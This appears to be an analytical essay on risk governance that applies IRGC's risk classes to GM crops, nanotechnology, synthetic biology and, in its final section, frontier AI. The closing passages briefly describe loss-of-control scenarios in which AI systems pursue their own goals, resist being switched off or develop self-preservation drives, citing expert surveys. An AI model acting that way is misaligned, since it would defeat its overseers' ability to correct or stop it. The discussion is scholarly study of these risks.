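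In March 2004 the government accepted the maize in principle, subject to conditions, but opposed growing the beet and the rape under the management used in the trials. Most people who filled in the debate's forms would have rejected all three crops, so the decision followed the field trials much more closely than it followed the debate. Bayer, the company behind the maize, abandoned it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The debate may have made ministers more cautious about those conditions, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the trials, the supermarkets' refusal to stock GM food, or the newspapers.

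This was therefore roughly the kind of public discussion IRGC would prescribe for an ambiguous risk, but it was not a test of IRGC's framework, because the organisers finished two years before the white paper appeared. Renn's citizens' juries also select participants at random, and the organisers did not, which was an important departure from the white paper's advice. The ten closed groups would have been a much better trial of the idea if they had been larger, randomly chosen and held after October.

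### The opt-out

The EU eventually accommodated the disagreement differently, through Directive 2015/412, which lets a member state block cultivation of a GM crop that the EU has approved. A government can ask the company to exclude the country's territory from the approval. If the company refuses, the government can ban the crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, provided those grounds do not contradict the EU's assessment of the risk to health and the environment.

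This last condition separates facts from values more clearly than most of the procedures in Renn's papers. Two countries can accept the same scientific assessment and make opposite decisions, and neither has to claim that the science supports its decision. By the first deadline, in October 2015, 17 member states and four regions had opted out, but Spain, which grows most of Europe's GM maize, had not.

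The arrangement looks like tolerance in IRGC's sense, since governments still disagree about GM crops but no longer have to outvote one another. It doesn't help objectors in Spain or farmers in France who want to grow the maize, and pollen can still cross borders. The opt-out also covers only cultivation, so countries that ban the crops still import GM soya for animal feed. In 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected it, partly because it might damage the single market.

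It took 17 years to get from the halt to the opt-out. No citizens' jury designed it, and it resembles the bargaining between representatives that Thompson and Tuden recommend when people agree about causes and disagree about outcomes. (They don't fully agree about causes here either, but the directive tells them to act as if they did.)

### Gene-edited plants after 2026

Newer techniques have reopened the question of what counts as a GM crop. A breeder can now change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, or insert a gene from a related plant, adding only what conventional breeding could have introduced. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants produced by the new mutagenesis techniques fall under the existing GMO law. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and Regulation 2026/1388 came into force on 16 July 2026. It applies from 17 July 2028, and until then the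 old GMO rules cover these plants.

The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 plants could also have come from conventional breeding, and authorities will treat them like any other crop after a verification procedure. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GMO label. *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls this the most radical change to the EU's GMO rules in three decades and adds that the risk assessment will be lighter for some category 2 plants.

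Supporters argue that if a plant is the same as one a breeder could have produced by crossing, using gene editing to make it can't make it more dangerous. That may well settle the interpretative part of the dispute, but many of the objections could still be made even if category 1 plants were perfectly safe. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports complaints that consumers won't be able to avoid the plants, that organic supply chains will contain them, and that patents will strengthen the large seed companies.

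The patent complaint received a partial answer. Developers will have to list relevant patents in a public database, and the Commission will publish a study of the effects on seed supply and competition, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). The complaint about choice received little answer. Under the compromise that negotiators reached in December 2025, seed of category 1 plants carries a label, which helps organic farmers, but food made from the plants does not. Because the law treats these plants as conventional, governments cannot use the opt-out for GM crops against them.

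The EU has moved part of the technology from the ambiguous class towards the simple one. Before doing so, the Commission held a 12-week public consultation in 2022 and took comments on its proposal for four months in 2023. These methods have the same weakness as the open part of *GM Nation?*, because the people who reply are those who already care. The new category could still be right. The dispute will have ended if shoppers do not mind, but if they do, they will complain about the missing label.

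### The two frames of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide). Substances can behave differently at this size. A given weight of powder has far more surface area when its particles are this small, so it may react faster, and the particles may reach organs that larger ones don't.

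IRGC published its white paper on nanotechnology in 2006, after two workshops and four surveys of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Roco and Renn, its main authors, summarise it in *Nanotechnology Risk Governance*, a chapter of the 2008 book that Renn and Walker edited. They stress that this case is forward-looking, unlike most of the others in the book. The case is the closest thing to a real trial of the four risk classes on a new technology.

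They sort the technology into four generations and then into two frames:

- **Frame 1** contains passive nanostructures, such as particles in a coating, whose properties stay the same in use. Roco and Renn class the risk as complex.
- **Frame 2** contains everything later. Active nanostructures, such as targeted drugs, change what they do during use, and their risk is uncertain. Large nanosystems and devices that engineers build molecule by molecule are also ambiguous, because people may disagree about whether anyone should make them.

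The work differs by risk class. In Frame 1, toxicologists should find out which particles are harmful, measure workers' exposure and agree on what to measure, since surface area may matter more than weight. Companies should follow voluntary international codes until governments write formal rules. In Frame 2, assessors should study scenarios and people's concerns, and there should be a public debate about which uses are desirable. Roco and Renn give the example of a chip that controls brain functions without a medical reason. Their traffic-light chart leaves the colour for brain modification undefined.

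They also wanted to keep problems in one frame from damaging the reputation of the other. If newspapers call everything "nanotechnology", an accident with a powder could discredit a cancer drug, and fear of brain implants could discredit a sun cream. This is a sensible worry, although it also suits companies with products in Frame 1.

Roco and Renn's label "complex" for Frame 1 is questionable, because they report only a limited understanding of how toxic these materials are, how they accumulate in the body and how much of them people take in. By IRGC's definition, that makes the risk uncertain, at least until researchers study these questions. If Roco and Renn had classified it as uncertain, the scheme would have called for precaution rather than voluntary codes for products that people already use on their skin.

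### What regulators did about nanomaterials

The voluntary approach had a poor start. Britain opened a voluntary reporting scheme for makers of nanomaterials in September 2006 and received 13 submissions in two years. The United States ran one from 2008 to 2009, and its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that companies had left out about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale. These results were predictable, because a company that reports a possible problem may attract attention that a competitor avoids by staying silent.

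Governments then made disclosure compulsory. Since 2013, France has required companies to declare nanomaterials to a national register, and the EU has required cosmetics makers to mark them in ingredient lists. Since January 2020, the EU has also required companies that register chemicals to give specific information about any nanoforms. The United States adopted a one-time reporting rule in 2017.

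All of this required a definition of a nanomaterial, a scientific convention of the kind that belongs in pre-assessment. In 2011 the European Commission recommended counting a material as nano if at least half of its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Counting particles gives a very different answer from weighing them. If half of the particles in a powder are 50 nanometres across and the other half 500, the powder meets the definition, but the small particles make up only about 0.1 per cent of its weight, because a particle ten times as wide weighs 1,000 times as much.

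More expert work on a supposedly complex risk can lead regulators to different conclusions, as it did with titanium dioxide. Manufacturers used the powder, which consists partly of nanoparticles, for decades to whiten sweets and chewing gum. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to genes and so could not set a safe dose. The EU banned titanium dioxide in food in 2022. British and Canadian authorities reviewed much the same evidence, were reassured, and kept it legal.

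In France, a national commission organised a public debate on nanotechnology, with 17 meetings in 2009 and 2010. Protesters who thought the government had already made its decisions disrupted several meetings, and the organisers had to cancel or restrict some of the later ones. The debate covered nanotechnology as a whole, which Roco and Renn advised against. However, the protesters objected to the timing and purpose of the debate, and splitting it into two frames would not have addressed their objection.

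Outside such meetings, nanotechnology never provoked a controversy like the one over GM crops. Frame 2 hasn't produced the conflict that IRGC expected, perhaps because few of its more dramatic products exist. The tiny fat particles that carry the active ingredient in some Covid-19 vaccines arguably belong to the second generation, and billions of people have received them. People argued bitterly about the vaccines, but mostly about side effects and compulsion. Drug regulators assessed the particles through ordinary clinical trials.

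### Synthetic biology as an uncertain risk

IRGC based its synthetic biology guidelines on a workshop in Geneva in October 2009, with 24 participants from universities, governments, companies and campaign groups. The guidelines concentrate on uncertainty, the class to which the 2017 edition of the framework assigns synthetic biology. As with nanotechnology, there are two frames, one for first-generation work, which extends existing genetic engineering, and one for second-generation work, which may produce things that nobody can yet describe.

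The IRGC guidelines admit that only the first phase of the framework, pre-assessment, really applies at such an early stage, because both the benefits and the risks are largely guesswork. They recommend regulating product by product and revising the rules as evidence arrives. A few are more specific:

- Companies that make DNA to order should screen the requests for dangerous sequences.
- Laboratories should set safety levels by what has changed in an organism as well as by the parent organism, since a heavily altered microbe may no longer behave like its parent.
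- Designers should limit an organism's ability to survive outside, for example by making it depend on a nutrient that nature doesn't supply.
- Patent holders should not be able to withhold information that regulators need to judge a risk.

Governments did some of this, but mostly not because of the guidelines, which already cite the voluntary American guidance on DNA screening from 2010. That same year, Craig Venter's team announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome, and a US presidential commission recommended "prudent vigilance" instead of a moratorium. More than 100 campaign groups called unsuccessfully for a moratorium in 2012. In 2024 the United States made screening a condition for federally funded researchers who buy DNA, but in May 2025 a presidential order called for those rules to be revised.

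In Europe, the GMO laws already covered most of synthetic biology, but the EU's scientific committees warned in 2014 that these laws might not be enough. SYNENERGENE's *Adaptive Biosafety Assessment as a Learning Process* quotes the committees as explaining that assessors normally compare a modified organism with a familiar one, and that some synthetic organisms have no suitable comparison. This supports IRGC's choice of risk class.

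### The warning about mirror life

The most serious warning about synthetic biology so far came from scientists in the field, and it concerned mirror-image bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. In principle, someone could build a bacterium with all of these reversed.

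In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror bacteria, argued in *Science* that nobody should make them. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably couldn't attack it. It could live on simple nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants over much of the world, and there would be no way to recall it. The scientists thought that such a bacterium was at least a decade away.

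"Confronting risks of mirror life" (Science, 2024) recommended that researchers not create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence shows that the bacteria would not be dangerous. It did not recommend stopping work on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and the organisers planned another in Singapore for 2026. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells. By the Manchester meeting, much of the disagreement was about how far research should go. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make drug manufacture much easier, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

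IRGC never classified mirror life because it closed in 2023, but the case fits its uncertain class very well. Nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, almost everyone agrees that one would be intolerable, and the harm would be widespread, persistent and irreversible, as in the WBGU's Pandora type. A ban also has few drawbacks while no one can build the organism. The argument about ribosomes is harder because waiting has a real drawback, and it resembles the stakeholder discussion Renn recommends for uncertain risks.

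The IRGC's 2010 guidelines anticipated a need for caution but not the danger of mirror bacteria. They suggest making synthetic organisms chemically distinct from natural ones as a safety measure, because the organisms would then interact less with their surroundings. People fear mirror bacteria for that same lack of interaction, because it would also weaken the immune response to them. Halogenated hydrocarbons were likewise thought safe because they were inert. The case of mirror bacteria is also a good argument for treating ignorance as a separate class, as Stirling does, because a regulator who had listed every known uncertainty in 2010 would probably have counted chemical distinctness as a protection.

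### Two classes for genetic engineering

IRGC put GM crops under ambiguity and synthetic biology under uncertainty, even though the two rely on many of the same techniques and the guidelines recommend existing GMO rules as the precedent for synthetic plants and microbes.

The objections don't explain the difference very well. The IRGC brief groups the published concerns about synthetic biology into seven areas, including monopolies and patents, global justice, and the charge of "playing God" by creating artificial life. People could know the biological facts and still disagree about these three, which are close to the objections Europeans have raised against GM crops. Under Renn's rule that ambiguity outranks uncertainty, an analyst who took these concerns seriously would have called for a broad public discussion.

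GM crops and synthetic biology differed mainly in their history. When IRGC labelled GM crops, newspapers had been covering the conflict for years. Synthetic biology had few products and no comparable movement against it. Participants at the Geneva workshop worried that one would appear, which the brief calls "the fear of the fear of the public". Joyce Tait wrote the chapter on GM crops in the Renn and Walker book and co-wrote the synthetic biology brief, so the contrast is unlikely to come from different authors interpreting the classes differently. The labels seem to reflect how much public conflict there had been by then.

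Risk classes also depend on the country. Americans were much more relaxed about GM crops than Europeans, as the IRGC brief notes, although both could read the same studies. An American agency that applied the scheme honestly might have classed the crops as complex instead of ambiguous. That isn't a fault in itself, because ambiguity is supposed to describe people's judgements rather than the plant, but it means an agency could not have assigned the class from knowledge of the plant alone.

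Early public reactions can also be misleading. In 1996 British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. An official who used those sales as a concern assessment would have found very little ambiguity, but by 1999 the supermarkets had withdrawn the purée.

For GM crops, the class came afterwards, so it did not predict anything. For synthetic biology, "uncertain" was a good description of the kind of trouble that arrived in 2024, but it is broad enough to have fitted many other surprises. Of the three papers, only the nanotechnology one made a fairly definite prediction, which was that different products would cause different kinds of dispute. It was roughly right that disputes over passive materials would be mostly among experts, though the experts disagreed for longer than it predicted. It also predicted that the first molecular nanosystems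 would appear between 2015 and 2020. Hardly any exist, so its prediction that people would fight over them remains untested.

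## Whether a risk can be classified before the dispute is settled

IRGC called GM crops ambiguous only after years of public conflict. An agency that wants to use the scheme has to assign a class much earlier, while the parties still disagree about what kind of risk they face. This makes the scheme look circular:

1. The class of a risk determines who takes part in the discussion and which measures apply.
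2. To assign the class, someone has to judge how much people know about the risk and whether their disagreement about it is legitimate.
3. In a contested case, the parties disagree about exactly those two things.
4. Whoever assigns the class therefore has to take a side in the dispute before the procedure for handling it has begun.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide coating for seeds. The company says toxicologists can work out the coating's effect on bees, which would make the risk complex. Beekeepers say nobody understands bees well enough for that, which would make the risk uncertain. A group of farmers objects to depending on one supplier for both seed and pesticide, which would make it ambiguous. If an official calls the risk complex, the decision goes to the toxicologists, and the farmers never get to argue that their objection should count.

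### The split over agricultural gene technology

Even a group of only experts can get stuck at the second step. WBGU, the German council that created the six mythological types, got stuck on agricultural gene technology. Its experts disagreed about how uncertain the risk was, then found that they had been judging different components of uncertainty. After that, they understood each other better but did not change their assessments.

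For example, a geneticist might call the uncertainty low because dozens of field trials gave very similar results, while an ecologist might call it high because nobody has followed the crop's wild relatives for more than a few years. Each can accept everything the other says, because she is thinking of measurement error and he is thinking of lack of knowledge. But an official who needs a single score still has to decide whether the consistent trials make up for the missing long-term studies.

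Better communication therefore didn't settle how to classify the risk, even among people who shared a typology and were used to working together. It could still have helped them decide what to do next. The geneticist and the ecologist could both support a ten-year study of the wild relatives without agreeing on whether to call the uncertainty high.

### Who picks the panel

In the *White Paper on Risk Governance*, Renn asks who decides a risk's class, and accepts that the parties may never agree. His main answer is a screening board, a mixed panel drawn from the teams that assess the risk and people's concerns, the risk managers, and key stakeholders such as industry, campaign groups and related agencies. The board classifies the risk, chooses how to assess it and organises later participation.

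A mixed panel stops one side from classifying the risk alone, but somebody has to appoint its members. Suppose four of a panel's nine members think the seed coating is a complex risk and four think it is ambiguous. Whoever appoints the ninth member then chooses the class. A second panel to appoint the first would not solve this, because somebody would have to appoint that panel too.

Opposing parties often find it easier to agree on who should sit on the board that decides whether the wider public should join than on how much is known about a risk. A company and beekeepers who disagree about how much anyone knows about bees might well agree to have two seats each. This works as long as they agree on who the parties are. Renn defines stakeholders as socially organised groups, so a gardener who belongs to no group has no seat on the board.

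Parties can also walk out. The Dutch council WRR reports that a national debate on biotechnology and food lost political support after campaign groups withdrew from the preliminary discussions. It also cites advice from another Dutch council, the RMNO, not to involve parties with large interests too early. Renn's board, by contrast, gives industry a seat from the start. Leaving the company and the beekeepers off the board would make it more neutral but give them less reason to accept its decision.

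If the board can't agree, Renn suggests a compromise based on the worst case. The members study how quickly people could detect harm, how good the surveillance is, and whether anyone could remove the source. The company and the beekeepers could accept a monitoring plan on these terms without agreeing on how to classify the risk. But monitoring assumes that somebody is using the coating, and counting dead bees doesn't address the objection of farmers who don't want to depend on one supplier.

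### Revising the class

The IRGC framework allows a risk's class to change. In the white paper, Renn recommends assigning the class before the assessment starts and revising it as data come in. The 2017 edition places classification after the appraisal. There is very little evidence for classifying a risk at the start, but if classification waits until after the appraisal, the people carrying out the appraisal have to decide whom to consult without a class to guide them.

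Revising a risk's classification depends on somebody noticing that it is wrong. This is easy when an agency invites the public to discuss a risk that nobody disputes, because hardly anyone comes, and the agency loses only an evening. It is much harder when the agency sends a disputed risk to toxicologists, because they will discuss toxicology without the people who could tell them what they are missing. The energy companies that planned fracking tests in Germany learned from the protests that the risk was disputed.

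IRGC adds that a risk's characteristics can shift over time, especially during a long process. WRR concludes that every classification has a "time index" and notes that a risk may become uncertain or ambiguous because a new party has entered the discussion. The class then depends partly on who takes part, which itself depends on the class. An agency that classifies a risk as complex, and so admits only engineers, may find at every review that the risk is still complex.

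### WRR on social engineering

WRR also criticises what it calls the social engineering perspective, the assumption that society can deal with hazards adequately, now and in the future, if experts analyse the risks and officials turn the analysis into rules. WRR aims this criticism both at the older approach of multiplying probability by damage and at treating uncertain and ambiguous risks as special cases to add to it. An agency that thinks this way calculates first and turns to precaution or public discussion only when the calculation fails. It relies on its own analysts to notice the failure, but WRR warns that bureaucracies have blind spots for whatever falls outside their procedures.

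WRR would reverse the order, having an agency investigate a risk before classifying it as simple. The agency would first ask whether there is reason to suspect substantial damage to people, society or the environment. It would then turn as much of the uncertainty as possible into risks that experts can estimate, and return to earlier steps when people object or new evidence appears.

This makes the first classification matter much less, but the process is still circular because someone has to decide when enough of the uncertainty has gone. A search for uncertainty can also miss a dispute about a well-understood risk, such as smoking. WRR keeps the four classes as a useful tool but objects to using them as exceptions within the old approach.

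### Arguing for a convenient class

Because the classification has consequences, each party has reason to argue for the class that suits it. The maker of the seed coating would like the risk classified as complex, because the discussion then focuses on studies it can pay for. A rival that sells an older coating would like it classified as uncertain, because precautions would keep the new product off the market. A minister who dreads the decision may prefer to call it ambiguous. WRR notes that organisers sometimes use public participation to gain time, let people vent their frustration or obstruct the political process. Renn likewise warns in the white paper that some parties may benefit if an inclusive process collapses.

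A class that is convenient for a party may still be the right one, and the rival may be right about the bees. Because an agency can't read motives, it can ask each party to write down, before the next study, which result would change its mind about the class. If the beekeepers answer that five years of healthy hives would change theirs, the agency can test for that. If a party can't name any result, it may be bluffing, or its objection may never have been about the evidence. In the second case, at least part of the risk is ambiguous.

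### Provisional classes and cautious defaults

One way to limit the damage is to make every class provisional and give it a review date. Renn already recommends revisiting simple risks regularly, because they often turn out to be complex, uncertain or ambiguous. Choosing the date involves a dilemma that WRR describes for public participation. If it happens too early, people have little idea what is at stake, but if it happens too late, others have already invested heavily or made irreversible decisions. Suppose the company will spend €2 million on a pilot plant in the first two years and €200 million on a factory in the third. A review at the end of the second year can still change the outcome, but in the fourth year reviewers would have to consider closing a staffed factory.

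An agency could also choose the more inclusive process whenever it is in doubt. *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation* supports a modest version of this, in which assessors consider perceptions of every risk that isn't plainly linear and routine.

The cost depends on what "inclusive" means. If an agency handles 200 new risks a year and a citizens' jury costs €100,000, a jury for each would cost €20 million. Holding a few focus groups on each risk, at €5,000 per risk, would cost €1 million. If ten proved disputed, juries for those would cost another €1 million, though this approach would miss some disputes.

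A third option is to take precautions while the risk is being classified. The agency could allow the seed coating only on a few isolated fields until it has assigned a class. Like other interim rules, this favours one side, here the beekeepers, so it needs a deadline. If the agency misses the deadline, a minister should decide, because automatic approval or an automatic ban would again reward one side for stalling.

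### The cost of the wrong class

An agency can also ask which classification mistake would be worst instead of which class is correct. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* reports a related recommendation by the US National Research Council, that the characterisation of a risk should depend mainly on the decision people face and less on the science alone.

Suppose the agency estimates the losses below for the seed coating, in millions of euros, including the cost of the procedure, delays, dead bees and any later conflict. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the risk will turn out to be mainly complex, a 20 per cent chance that it will be mainly uncertain and a 20 per cent chance that it will be mainly ambiguous.

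| Procedure | Loss if complex | Loss if uncertain | Loss if ambiguous | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 1 | 40 | 60 | 20.6 | 50 |
| Precaution | 10 | 5 | 30 | 13 | 20 |
| Public discussion | 15 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

For the expert panel, the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 60, or 20.6. Precaution has the lowest expected loss, at 13. The expert panel has the highest, even though the risk is probably complex, because the panel's loss is 40 or 60 if the risk isn't complex.

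Regret is the difference between the loss from a procedure and the smallest loss possible for that class of risk. If the agency uses an expert panel and the risk is ambiguous, it loses 60 when it could have lost 10, so its regret is 50. Under the minimax regret rule, the agency picks the procedure whose largest regret is smallest, which here is public discussion. The rule doesn't require probabilities, which is useful when the parties dispute them.

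Choosing a procedure by expected loss doesn't require exact probabilities either. If the uncertain and ambiguous classes are equally likely, the expert panel is best when the risk has more than about a 78 per cent chance of being complex. Precaution is best between 33 and 78 per cent, and public discussion is best below 33 per cent. A company scientist who puts the chance at 70 per cent and a beekeeper who puts it at 40 per cent disagree about the class, but with these losses both should choose precaution.

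The parties may still disagree about the losses, however. The figure of 30 is the loss from responding with precaution when the disagreement is about values. If it were below 25, the minimax regret rule would choose precaution instead of public discussion. The company might say 15, because it sees the farmers' complaint as minor, while the farmers might say 50. Toxicologists can't tell the agency who is right, but the parties are now arguing about one number, and the agency can show them where it would change the decision.

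### How far the circularity goes

The argument defeats a scheme in which experts classify a risk once and that class determines everything else, because the experts would have to settle part of the dispute in advance and nobody they excluded could correct them. It leaves room for other forms of classification, because people can often agree on a procedure, a review date or a monitoring plan while they still disagree about the class.

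Renn's defence of the scheme in the white paper supports the same conclusion. Marjolein van Asselt, a Dutch risk researcher, had criticised the scheme for linking each characteristic of a risk too rigidly to one form of discussion. Renn replied that it offers general orientation, not a strict recipe for participation. If so, the first step of the circularity argument is weaker, because a wrong class no longer automatically excludes anyone from the discussion. But an agency that wants to keep the farmers out can also say that the scheme is only a guide.

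The hardest judgement to avoid is whether an objection is legitimate, and an agency can't make that judgement fairly without hearing the objection first. It should therefore hear the farmers before it classifies the seed coating, even if it then concludes that their complaint belongs in competition law. Hearing them would still leave out people who would object to the coating but have not yet heard of it.

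## Where frontier AI risk falls in the scheme

An agency can at least try to put a seed coating in a single risk class, because farmers use it for one purpose. People use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for almost anything, and its dangers have little in common. For example, people can use the same model to write convincing scam emails in forty languages, which the police may be able to help with, and to replace a translator, which is not a police matter.

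The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups the dangers by origin into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as changes in the labour market. IRGC's scheme instead divides them by what people know and what they dispute, so at least four parts of frontier AI risk need separate treatment.

| Part | Main class | Reason |
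|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Complex | Analysts have records of past attacks, and hardly anyone defends the harm |
| Help with biological weapons | Uncertain | Past attacks are too few to estimate from, but nearly everyone would find one intolerable |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Uncertain, with interpretative ambiguity | It has no precedent, and experts read the early signs differently |
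| Effects on work and power | Ambiguous | People disagree about which changes are harms and who should bear them |

### Reasons for the four classes

Criminals attack computers every day, so analysts have data on the losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that losses from cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median AI expert in the institute's survey expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts differ by about half, a manageable gap that better data should narrow. For attacks that shut down a whole country's power grid, there is no past series to extrapolate from, so that part of cyber misuse is uncertain.

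Researchers don't know how much a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Suppose an attacker has to complete four steps, with a 1 in 10 chance at each, so the chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. A model that raises the chance at one step to 1 in 2 raises the total to 1 in 2,000, but a model that does this at every step raises it to 1 in 16. Researchers can't test the whole sequence safely, and tests with harmless microbes are only partly relevant. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice. This follows the precautionary strategy that IRGC recommends for uncertain risks. Some disagreement about values remains, since biologists who study viruses lose useful help when a model refuses to answer, but nobody argues that an epidemic would be acceptable.

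AI's effects on work are partly a question for economists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a split between people who expect large-scale job losses and people who expect modest productivity gains, and later data will show which group was closer. But even if everyone agreed that AI would eliminate ten million jobs and raise average incomes by a fifth, a trade unionist and an investor could still disagree about whether to allow it.

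The danger to political power is also partly a question of fact. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Some writers expect a slower change, "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of the work of companies and governments. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such scenarios are unlikely because they assume uninterrupted technical progress and leave out how society would react. Even if the scenarios prove accurate, people may disagree about whether the change is a loss. For example, if a patient lets a system choose her treatment because it chooses better than she does, some people may think she has given up power, while others may think she has used it sensibly.

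### Loss of control in the decision tree

Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require, though relevant abilities were improving. The five questions used to place the old dam in one of WBGU's mythological types give different results for loss of control depending on who answers them. In the table below, the worried expert believes advanced AI may pursue goals of its own and resist being switched off, while the sceptical expert believes it will remain a tool.

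| Question | Worried expert | Sceptical expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can experts estimate the greatest possible damage? | Yes: everyone dies | Yes: a costly failure, until someone switches the system off |
| 2. Would it be widespread, persistent and irreversible? | Doesn't arise. If it did, yes | Doesn't arise. If it did, no |
| 3. Is the damage high? | Yes | No, and many people fear it: the type is Medusa |
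| 4. Can experts estimate the probability? | No, because it has never happened: the type is Cyclops | Doesn't arise. If it did, yes: close to zero |
| 5. Is the probability high? | Doesn't arise. If it did, yes | Doesn't arise. If it did, no |

Other answers are just as reasonable. A sceptic who thinks nobody can say anything useful about the worst case would answer no to questions 1 and 2 and classify the risk as Pythia. A worried expert who also answered no to question 1 would classify it as Pandora. A regulator could therefore choose any of four types, out of six, before discussing figures. The choice affects policy, because the scheme recommends building public confidence for Medusa risks and research and monitoring for Cyclops risks.

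Numerical forecasts don't settle the matter either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports forecasts from a 2023 project of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median was 20 per cent among worried participants and 0.12 per cent among sceptics. Spread evenly over 77 years, these equal about 1 in 345 a year and 1 in 64,000 a year. The invented threshold in the dam example counted a probability as high if it exceeded 1 in 100 a year. Neither forecast meets that threshold, so both groups would classify the risk as Damocles, although the worried group thinks it more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics do.

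A higher estimate of the risk changes the classification. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is more than 1 in 100 a year, which would make the risk Cassandra, or intolerable if the damage would follow without a long delay. The threshold is also hard to defend here because it came from a dam that might kill 2,000 people, and a regulator might want a much stricter one for a danger to everybody. If the threshold were 1 in 100,000 a year, even the sceptics' figure would count as high.

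### What the surveys measured

The institute conducted its survey on major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. A third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in a three-round Delphi process in late 2025.

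| Outcome | Respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, with no date | AI Impacts | Median 10%, mean 18% |
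| More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion of losses, by 2030 | Delphi survey | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

The outcomes differ too much for the answers to be compared directly, but the first and last rows both use a figure of $100 billion. Assuming that the event in the first row would happen, experts gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031, so their overall chance for that date is roughly 15 per cent (0.62 × 0.25). If the 18 risks in the Delphi survey were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, and the Delphi experts may have counted slow losses, such as unemployment, as well as distinct events. Even so, the two panels probably disagree.

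The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Only 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more, so a few different answers would have lowered the median. Wording also had a large effect. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines being able to automate every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks.

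Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among researchers in 2023. People who attend an event on AI extinction are presumably more worried about it than most, as with the open meetings of *GM Nation?*.

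None of these medians shows whether the experts are unsure or confidently disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts by the institute's expert panel to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. WBGU's criterion of incertitude would merge the two.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

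Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. For example, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

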